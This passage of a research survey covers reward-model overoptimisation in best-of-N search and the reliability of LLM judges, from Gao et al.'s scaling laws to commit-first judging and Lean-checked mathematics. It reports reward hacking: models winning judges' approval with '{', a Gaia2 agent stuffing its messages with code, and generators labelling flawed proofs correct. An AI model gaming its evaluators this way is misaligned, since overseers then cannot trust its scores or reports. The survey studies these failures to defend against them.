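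Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator. This made them suspect that verifiers often rely on rough signs of quality, which wrong solutions can also show, instead of checking the reasoning.

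Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer helped. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

### The 2022 scaling laws

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes far more human ratings than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. The search used only a small model's scores, while the researchers tracked the gold score.

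They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the generator's usual outputs. For best-of-N, it depends only on N. Let u be a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. An ordinary draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the winner of N draws has the density N·u^(N−1). Comparing the two distributions gives

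KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

where log is the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is 1.40 for N = 10 and 5.91 for N = 1,000, so making the search a hundred times as large only about quadruples it.

Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of the KL divergence. With the gold score set to zero for the unselected generator, its average followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

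Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The first term, αd, is the initial gain, and the second is the loss from overoptimisation. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

The table shows an invented example of best-of-N with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

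| N | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because d grows slowly with N. In this example, the gold score would return to zero only at about 24 million candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted well. This test makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterwards.

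Random error alone can't explain the decline, because in the Gaussian model drawing more candidates never lowers the winner's expected quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits this explanation if they extrapolate better.

More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat guessing. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A larger generator produced better answers before selection and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller generator's.

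KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model, as measured by KL, for a similar improvement, partly because some changes to a model's outputs affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the scaling laws may not hold for stronger ones.

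### What more comparisons add

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

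Their theory starts from a simple limit. Suppose the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, so the search can't be expected to do better than pick the best of those 2M. A second limit comes from the KL divergence, K, that the search uses. Together they give

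gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller limit, the maximum gain grows in proportion to √K, which is Gao and colleagues' d. When the data are the limit, more selection can't help, and the maximum gain grows only with about √(log M).

This growth is very slow. If the formula holds, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons takes ten times as many new labels as going from 3,000 to 30,000 did, but adds slightly less.

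The experiments fit this pattern. For the smallest reward model and error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to distinguish the two. With the two larger models and error-free labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M. However, each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit of larger datasets may have come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

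Gao and colleagues used labels without random errors, but real raters often disagree. Aouad and colleagues simulated this disagreement by adding chance to the choice of preferred answer, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The same formula then explained about 95–96% of the variation, though plain log M explained slightly more for the smallest model. Their theory predicts the same rate of growth with noisy labels, but only once there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out.

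Under the new law, selecting harder eventually stops helping but never does harm, because the theory assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of its data. The 2022 law describes real reward models, whose gold scores fall after the peak. Aouad and colleagues fitted their law only to the highest gold score that each reward model reached at any N, so the good fit is not evidence about what happens after the peak. The law estimates how much a well-chosen N can gain, but finding that N still requires some way to measure true quality.

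### Why the largest errors matter most

Two reward models with the same average error can perform very differently in a large search, because the search picks candidates with extreme scores. Their performance depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size, while in a *heavy-tailed* distribution it falls more slowly.

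In the Gaussian model, if quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, candidates that score 10 have an average quality of 5, so selecting for high scores raises quality. A quality of 5 with an error of 5 is much more likely than a score of 10 that comes from quality or error alone.

Suppose instead that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. An error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 candidates, while a quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. Almost every candidate that scores above 10 does so because of a large error, and the average quality of these candidates is only about 0.3. For candidates that score above 100, the average is about 0.03. The harder the search selects, the closer the winner's true quality comes, on average, to that of a randomly chosen candidate.

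*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both results in general form for errors that are independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is much lighter-tailed, the gain in quality from raising the required score eventually falls towards zero. If the error is light-tailed enough and quality has no upper limit, the gain grows without bound.

They also show that a common safeguard in reinforcement learning can fail. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence, to keep the model close to its original behaviour. With heavy-tailed scores, a model could give an answer with an enormous false score once in 1,000 attempts and behave as before the rest of the time. Its average score would be very high and its penalty small, but its answers would be no better. Capping the scores prevents this, but it also discards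 information when very large values are real, as with a trading system's profits and losses.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, as did one reward model's scores for 30,000 random strings of text. The other reward model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automatic search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to cause this kind of failure, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

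If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, Gao and colleagues should not have seen a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with a quality between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored without error. The score is right on average at every level of quality. Yet a score above 10 requires either a quality above 10 or a mediocre candidate with an error of at least 9. Both are rare, but the second is far more likely, so selecting hard enough returns mediocre candidates.

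### Combining several reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. It compared three ways to combine the five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

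Suppose the five models score one answer 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another answer 3 each. The first answer has the higher average, 3.4 to 3, because one model overrates it. The second wins if answers are ranked by their lowest score, or if the penalty for disagreement is large enough.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers and scored the results with a larger gold model. With accurate labels, all three ways of combining reward models avoided overoptimisation, and their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single model. With 25% of the labels reversed, the advantage grew to as much as 75%, but the plain average began to overoptimise, while the other two combinations did not. In reinforcement learning, these two reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which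 noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Disagreement between the models can reveal only the errors they don't share. If all five learned from the same data that long answers are good, even their lowest score for a rambling answer will be too high. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues that Aouad and colleagues cite.

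### Choosing a smaller N, or selecting less greedily

The simplest remedy is to stop before quality falls. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why the right stopping point depends on the reward model's error. Let ε² be the average squared error of its scores over the generator's ordinary outputs. The squared error of the winner can't exceed the sum of the squared errors of all N candidates, which averages Nε². The winner's average error is therefore at most

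√N × ε

Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, and a reward model is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a score of 1. Its ε is only 0.01, so it looks excellent in an ordinary test. Best-of-100 has a 1% chance of including such an answer, but best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance. A larger N also makes a good answer more likely, so the best N balances the two effects. The best N can differ from prompt to prompt, and finding it requires reliable labels. Huang and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, best-of-N falls short of the best achievable guarantee even with an ideal N.

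Their alternative, *pessimistic selection*, doesn't always submit the top-scoring answer. It gives each answer the weight

w = max(0, score − λ) / c

Here c sets how cautious the method is, and the algorithm chooses the threshold λ so that the weights average 1. It then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It never accepts answers below the threshold, and above it, it is more likely to accept answers with higher scores.

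Pessimistic selection protects against rare errors because its largest possible weight limits how much more often it returns an answer than the generator produces it. If the largest weight is 20, a faulty answer that appears once in 10,000 draws makes up at most about 0.2% of what the method returns, no matter how many answers it draws. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right c, the method comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can achieve in their setting. For any fixed c, increasing N can't push the method's expected quality below a certain level. In a GSM8K test with an existing reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of pessimistic selection did not fall.

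The same limit applies to rare good answers. If an excellent solution appears once in 10,000 draws, the method returns it at most about 0.2% of the time, even when the reward model scores it correctly. The method also does little to prevent mistakes that are common in the generator's ordinary outputs. Pessimistic selection is therefore better suited to tasks that need a reliably good answer than to tasks that need an exceptional one. The best value of c depends on the reward model's error and on how rare good answers are, both of which are usually unknown.

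### Collecting fresh labels

People can also label the answers that the search now favours and retrain the reward model on them. This gives it data in the region where it was extrapolating. Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of retraining each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

Four rounds would therefore add about 1.4βd. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Because α is fixed, the estimate implies that fresh labels would reduce the loss from overoptimisation but not the effect of ordinary random error. If the raters overrate the selected answers, the retrained reward model would too.

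### What a gold model can miss

Gold models make these experiments affordable, but they are learned evaluators too and can misjudge answers, as an example from Gao and colleagues' experiment shows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a worse answer, about potholes, which got a higher gold score of 0.55.

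A decline in the gold score shows that the trained reward model's scores have diverged from the gold model's. It can't reveal mistakes that both models make, which are plausible because the trained model learned from the gold model's labels. Experiments of this kind may therefore underestimate overoptimisation, or place the peak at too large an N. The GSM8K results are firmer evidence that true quality can fall, because each solution was checked against an answer key. But they cover only problems with known answers, for which a search has little need of a reward model.

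## Can an LLM judge take the place of a fitness function?

Training a reward model takes thousands of labelled comparisons, but an LLM judge needs only a prompt describing what to look for. Developers can therefore try evolutionary search on tasks that nobody knows how to score with a program, such as building an application or proposing a research idea. Judges have helped such searches improve their candidates, but they also repeatedly approve some wrong answers, especially on tasks they could not do themselves.

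### Splitting a request into yes-or-no requirements

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for judges. Its system, MADE, uses one language model to split the user's request into yes-or-no requirements, such as "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does the title exist?". A second model writes four candidate solutions. The judge, a stronger model, checks every candidate against every requirement and comments on what to fix. Each candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets. The higher-scoring half become parents, which the second model revises using the judge's comments. MADE also copies the best candidates unchanged into the next generation.

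The main test used DevAI, a set of software projects. In the table, a requirement counts as met only if the program also meets the earlier requirements it depends on.

| System | Requirements met | Whole tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 5.7% | 0% | $1.19 |
| OpenHands | 26.5% | 1.8% | $6.38 |
| GPT-Pilot | 39.9% | 5.5% | $3.92 |
| MADE, best of the first four candidates | 48.5% | 3.6% | $0.07 |
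| MADE, after three generations | 61.9% | 1.8% | $0.28 |

MADE finished 22 points ahead of GPT-Pilot, the best of the other systems. It already led by 8.6 points at the start, so three generations of evolution added the other 13.4. The paper does not compare MADE with best-of-N on the same budget, so some of that gain may come from making more attempts.

The share of whole tasks solved fell from 3.6% to 1.8%. These figures match two tasks and one task out of 55, so the fall could easily be chance. It is still odd, because MADE keeps its top-scoring candidates. If both figures come from the same run, a complete solution should have survived unless the judge misjudged it or MADE's list of requirements differed from the benchmark's. GPT-Pilot met far fewer requirements but completed more tasks, which matters to someone who needs a working application.

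MADE also raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 72% to 95% on the hard part of InfoBench, which tests complicated instructions. On BigGen, a test of reasoning and planning, it raised the average score from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. But the judge that guided the search also assigned the BigGen scores. They would probably have risen even without any real improvement, because the search kept whatever that judge scored highly.

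### Asking the judge to answer first

Judges tend to make the more harmful kind of mistake, which is accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), these made up about 60–65% of the errors by the three best small judges.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how selection affects such errors. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged its own work. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed hidden tests. When the search used the judge to choose among 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

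Zhou then tried two prompts on GSM8K answers from a model trained to win the judge's approval. When told to work out the problem itself while looking at the candidate answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, a method called *commit-first judging*, it accepted only 1.2%.

It works because a wrong candidate can match the judge's independent answer only if the judge has made the same mistake. If the judge accepts only exact matches, then

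false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit was about 7%.

The exact match also means that every accepted answer is the judge's own, so the search cannot find anything the judge could not have produced alone. In Zhou's experiment, the generator had to answer without reasoning and was right only about 20% of the time, so using the judge's answers directly would have worked better than searching. Commit-first judging is therefore more useful for training or auditing a weaker model than for solving problems that are too hard for the judge.

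Answering first does not help a judge that usually gets the task wrong. On the programming problems, this method narrowed the gap between approval and correctness from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the method in an ordinary search on four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, working from the two best programs of the previous round. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, using a judging method from DeepEval, a popular testing package. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

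One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap, so (1, 2) and (2, 3) should become (1, 3), while (1, 2) and (3, 4) should stay separate. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), a case that no visible test covered. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for giving a perfect score.

The gap between score and correctness was there from the first round, so it did not take many rounds of search to find a loophole. The generator and the judge, both made by Anthropic, seem to share a misreading of the task, and the score contained no information that could correct it.

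Commit-first judging reduced the number of such programs to zero in both runs, but it did worse than the standard method on a task about parsing written durations. The standard runs produced 37 and 41 faulty programs that scored highly, but both recovered and ended with correct programs. The commit-first runs produced 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, and one commit-first run ended with an evaluator score of 0.99 and programs that did exactly as badly on the hidden tests as that solution. On the remaining two tasks, the generator wrote correct programs from the start, so there were no errors for the judge to miss.

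A smaller and cheaper judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave high scores to far fewer faulty programs on the interval task. In a single run with the standard method, only 4 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. Gozel also had each judge try to solve the tasks three times. Haiku solved the interval task every time and Opus solved it once, but neither solved the duration task. A judge's ability to solve the particular task was a better guide to how reliably it scored programs than its general strength.

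These figures also suggest that commit-first judging was lucky on the interval task. The judge commits to one solution per run, so if Opus solves the task a third of the time, it had a one in nine chance of starting both runs with a correct solution. Three attempts are too few to measure Opus's success rate well, and the whole study is small. Gozel, its only author, is founding a company that assesses automatic evaluators, but has published the hidden tests and the record of every candidate so that others can check the results.

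Few developers use commit-first judging yet. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations in eight popular testing frameworks and found that none used it. In nine, the judge was instructed to reason step by step with the candidate already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

### Which loopholes does training find?

Some text wins a judge's approval whatever the task is. Certain judges, for example, accept a single opening brace, "{", as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of 14 such patterns a small model would exploit first if its only training reward was a judge's approval. Their prediction used two rates that they measured before training:

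exposure = responses per training step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. In four further runs, the model produced one pattern about four to six times as often as another that the judge was more likely to accept. The more common pattern came first in all four, but the other later replaced it in three.

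Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how well a judge resisted exploitation. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs, compared with one in three for a judge with 93.3% accuracy. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the other did so on 13%.

These patterns are rare in a model that has not learned them. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 in 174,760 responses, so they added examples to the model's fine-tuning data. Runs without the added examples showed no exploitation. Even with them, a pattern typically had to be rewarded several hundred times before the model learned it. A search, however, can select a pattern that occurs only once, if it draws enough candidates to include it. At the natural rate, 10,000 draws have about a 66% chance of including at least one. The risk is greatest on hard problems,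 where the search has few genuine answers to select instead.

A judge can also be the weak point in an otherwise exact checker. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta for agents that use simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with the correct ones, requiring exact matches for details such as an email's identifier and using an LLM judge for the wording of messages. When the team trained an agent against an early version of the verifier, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, and the judge approved wrong answers. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

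The exploit appeared on search questions, where the agent's final message is the only action to check, so the judge matters most. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the full verifier's approvals were right, compared with 53% for an LLM judge working alone.

### Ranking research ideas by tournament

Research ideas come with neither tests nor an answer key. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which agents based on the language model Gemini propose, criticise and revise hypotheses. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses using a prompt for a scientific debate, and the system turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings. These follow the same formula as a reward model's scores but on a different scale. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. A rating summarises how often the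 ranking agent preferred a hypothesis to its rivals.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses kept rising as it used more compute. This is weak evidence that the later hypotheses were better, because ratings would also rise if the system were only learning to suit the judge. Co-Scientist also earned higher ratings than other models on 15 goals, but that comparison has the same problem because it used Co-Scientist's own rating system.

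Other evidence does not depend on the ratings. On 11 research goals, experts who did not know which system had written each hypothesis gave Co-Scientist's the highest scores for novelty and impact. Laboratory tests supported some of its proposals, including drugs that act against acute myeloid leukaemia cells and targets for treating liver fibrosis. Its explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria also matched a finding that researchers had not yet published.

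Specialists took part in all three biomedical projects, so the results support the combination of system and experts more than the ranking. To test the ranking directly, researchers could take hypotheses from the top, middle and bottom of a tournament and have experts who don't know the ratings review them or test them in experiments.

Studies of other judges give some idea of what such a test might find. They use Kendall's tau to measure agreement between two rankings. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. In *Before the Action* (2026), experts and an LLM judge each made the same 1,500 comparisons of hypotheses. Their rankings had a tau of 0.90 overall but only 0.53 in biomedical science, the field of most of Co-Scientist's research goals. A tau of 0.53 means that the two rankings put about 76% of pairs in the same order.

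*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) tested LLM judges on the harder task of ranking individual proposals that address the same research question. The best judge, GPT-4.1, reached a tau of 0.42 with a human panel, compared with 0.57 for individual human reviewers. The judges agreed with people most on clarity and less on novelty and feasibility, which matter more when choosing an idea to pursue. Even perfect agreement with experts would not show that the top-ranked ideas work.

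### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

MADE's judge gave repeatable scores. Zhao and colleagues added noise to images of charts and had the judge score them several times. About 93% of the variation in scores came from differences between the charts, and 7% from chance.

Differences between charts include both real quality and the judge's biases. Suppose, as before, that quality has a spread of s, bias a spread of b and noise a spread of e, and that the three are independent. Then

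repeatability = (s² + b²) / (s² + b² + e²)

correlation with true quality = s / √(s² + b² + e²)

With a repeatability of 0.93, the scores correlate at 0.97 with true quality if there is no bias. If bias varies as much as quality does, the correlation is only 0.68, and averaging more scores would barely raise it.

Real judges can be consistent but inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. The judge in Gozel's interval task was also consistent, approving almost every faulty program in both runs.

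### Comparing the remedies

Splitting a task into requirements gives the judge narrower questions, which should reduce noise. But a search can exploit whatever the list leaves out, as it can with a test suite. Narrow questions also don't help if the judge misinterprets them. Gozel's judge praised the interval bug despite having explicit evaluation steps and a scoring guide, and requiring a yes-or-no verdict did not prevent the problem.

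A judge's written comments can help the generator more than scores alone. On MatPlotBench, a test of chart drawing, MADE scored 59.9 out of 100 with the judge's comments and 54.3 with only its scores. Since the judge also supplied the final scores, some of the difference could come from the generator using the comments to match the judge's preferences.

Giving the judge a reference answer can make it much more accurate. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong answers, from 64.5% to 91.9%. The paper concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable but does harm when there are many acceptable answers. With summaries, for example, the reference led the judge to flag correct sentences as errors, although the size of this effect depended on the scoring method. *Judging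 Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. The judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments were also given the correct answer, and some still accepted "{" as an answer.

Commit-first judging replaces the reference with the judge's own answer, so it can be used on new problems, but it is safe only on problems the judge can solve. Gozel's check, in which the judge first attempts some of the tasks itself, cost a few pence per judge. It requires hidden tests for those tasks, so it is most useful when a team can test a sample of its tasks but has to judge the rest.

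Changing judges between rounds would stop a search from adapting to the quirks of one model, but a flaw that fools every judge would keep its advantage. The closest evidence suggests that many flaws are of this kind. Zhou's model learned to fool a Qwen judge, yet judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families still unanimously accepted 55% of its wrong answers. Training against all three together raised this to 73%, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that LLM judges repeat another evaluator's mistakes more often than chance predicts.

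Another approach uses LLM judges only before the search begins. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that control robots. A language model first wrote several scoring programs, and the team ran them all on the same recorded attempts at a task. LLM judges voted for the best one, the model wrote variations on it, and the process repeated. The final scoring program stayed fixed while the control programs evolved. This search did better than two other evolutionary methods on the actual task, while searches with scoring programs that had not evolved failed.

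A fixed scoring program gives the same candidate the same score every time, and people can read and test it before the search starts. However, any gap in the program lasts for the whole search. The program also needs something to measure, such as where a robot has put a block. No comparable measurement exists for how promising a research idea is.

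## How do results differ when the same kind of work is judged instead of checked?

The best way to see how much the evaluator matters is to apply two evaluators to the same answers, or at least to the same kind of work. Comparing a search for Lean proofs with a search for research ideas can't show this, because the two searches differ in much more than their evaluators. Researchers have compared evaluators on the same kind of work in mathematical proofs, software repairs and ideas for AI research. In all three, many answers that satisfied one evaluator failed a stricter one.

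### Written proofs approved by a language model

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that an online database then listed as open. Aletheia, which uses Gemini Deep Think, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checks them with an LLM judge. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 212 answers came back as potentially correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

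| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Fewer than a third of the approved answers were correct mathematics, and about one in 15 answered the intended question. The judge was still useful, because the team didn't have enough experts to read 700 answers. But the team didn't grade the answers the judge rejected, so we don't know how many correct ones it missed, and 13 out of 700 is not the generator's success rate.

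Most of the misreadings arose because nobody had given Aletheia the database's definitions, so it interpreted technical terms in another valid sense, which often made the problem trivial. A few problem statements were wrong, including that of problem 75, where the mistake was in Erdős's own paper.

Most of the 13 good answers were not new. Aletheia found five in published papers, and the team later found that four others already existed. That left four that seemed new, two of which solved only part of a problem. The experts thought none of the four was worth a research paper by itself. At one stage the team had counted nine new solutions, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still reports five. Searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took the team longer than checking the proofs.

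The mathematicians' grades were not perfectly reliable either. Most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly to narrow the pool. On problem 1051, four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original answer and one rejected it. They disagreed about whether a step Aletheia attributed to "standard comparison theorems" needed a proof, and discussion didn't resolve the disagreement.

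### What changes when Lean checks the proof

AlphaProof Nexus, which solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, had to produce proofs that Lean accepted. Lean's check rules out the largest group in the table, the fundamentally flawed proofs, before an expert reads anything, but it does not rule out the second group. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare each solved statement with the original problem, and two needed rewording. Both concerned the density of a set of numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that it contains. Mathematicians define density in several ways, and the system had proved results about one kind when the problems were about another. It then solved the corrected versions too.

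Something similar happened with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system solved it for real-valued functions, but Green confirmed that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that the counterexample worked.

Tsoukalas and colleagues required the system to prove that the formal definition of an integer sequence produced its first few known terms before attempting a conjecture about it. This automatic check catches many faulty definitions, but not mistakes in the conjecture itself. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), people reviewed all 44 conjectures that the system resolved and found no faulty translations into Lean.

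Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which another AI system, Aristotle, translated into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of these problems, number 397, turned out to match a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team.

AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of its problems, and Aletheia found apparently new solutions to 0.6% of its own. These rates aren't a fair comparison because the two projects used different models and budgets. AlphaProof Nexus also attempted only problems that people had already stated in Lean, which may be easier or clearer than the rest.

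Problem 1051 comes closer to a direct comparison. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated a later paper on the problem into 8,513 lines of Lean, including 111 lemmas and theorems. Lean requires a proof of every step, so there is no room to argue about whether a step is standard. But the system translated the later paper, not the answer the five mathematicians had graded, so its success doesn't show which of them was right.

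Some problems have an automatic check that is weaker than a proof. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a program accepts a formula for a constant whose exact form is unknown if the formula matches the constant's known numerical value to as many as 20 digits. A match that close is strong evidence, but the researchers treat the formula as a conjecture until someone proves it. They also need an LLM judge to reject answers that break the rules, such as a "formula" that contains a hidden numerical integration.

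### How DeepSeek trained a proof verifier

Searching for written proofs would be much easier if a language model could grade them reliably. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to do this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of the proofs. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

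The verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's training reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the error that justifies the score. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports as well, and used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's average grade for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final grades, part of this rise could come from the verifier adapting to the meta-verifier rather than reporting errors more accurately.

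*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) similarly uses one step to propose errors and another to check them, so that the filter can remove more invalid proofs without discarding many valid ones.

The DeepSeek team next trained a generator to write proofs and assess them accurately. Before this training, a generator prompted to assess its own proofs tended to label them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the verifier's score for the proof at 0.76 and the quality of the self-assessment at 0.24. A flawed proof therefore received a higher reward if the self-assessment identified the mistake than if it labeled the proof correct.

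As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced the human scores with automatic ones. The verifier wrote several reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier checked every report of an error. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof received a 1. The team left out unclear cases. In spot checks, the automatic scores agreed well with the experts' judgments. But a proof with a mistake that the verifier misses can enter the next round of training as an example of a correct proof.

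For the hardest problems, one model both generated and verified the proofs. The search began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the reports from these checks to revise the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. According to expert graders, the search solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

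Repeated checks help only with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each check has an independent 5% chance of catching an error, the chance that all 64 checks miss it is about 4%. Requiring a proof to pass every check also works only if the verifier rarely rejects correct proofs. If each check had a 2% chance of rejecting a correct proof, only 27% of correct proofs would pass all 64.

DeepSeek's results look far better than Aletheia's, but the difficulty of the problems could explain much of the difference. A verifier might, for example, accept 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. About 95% of the proofs it accepts would then be correct if the generator is right half the time, but only 27% if the generator is right 2% of the time, as it might be on open problems. Contest organisers also check their questions for ambiguity, so the generator is less likely to misread a question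 and prove the wrong statement.

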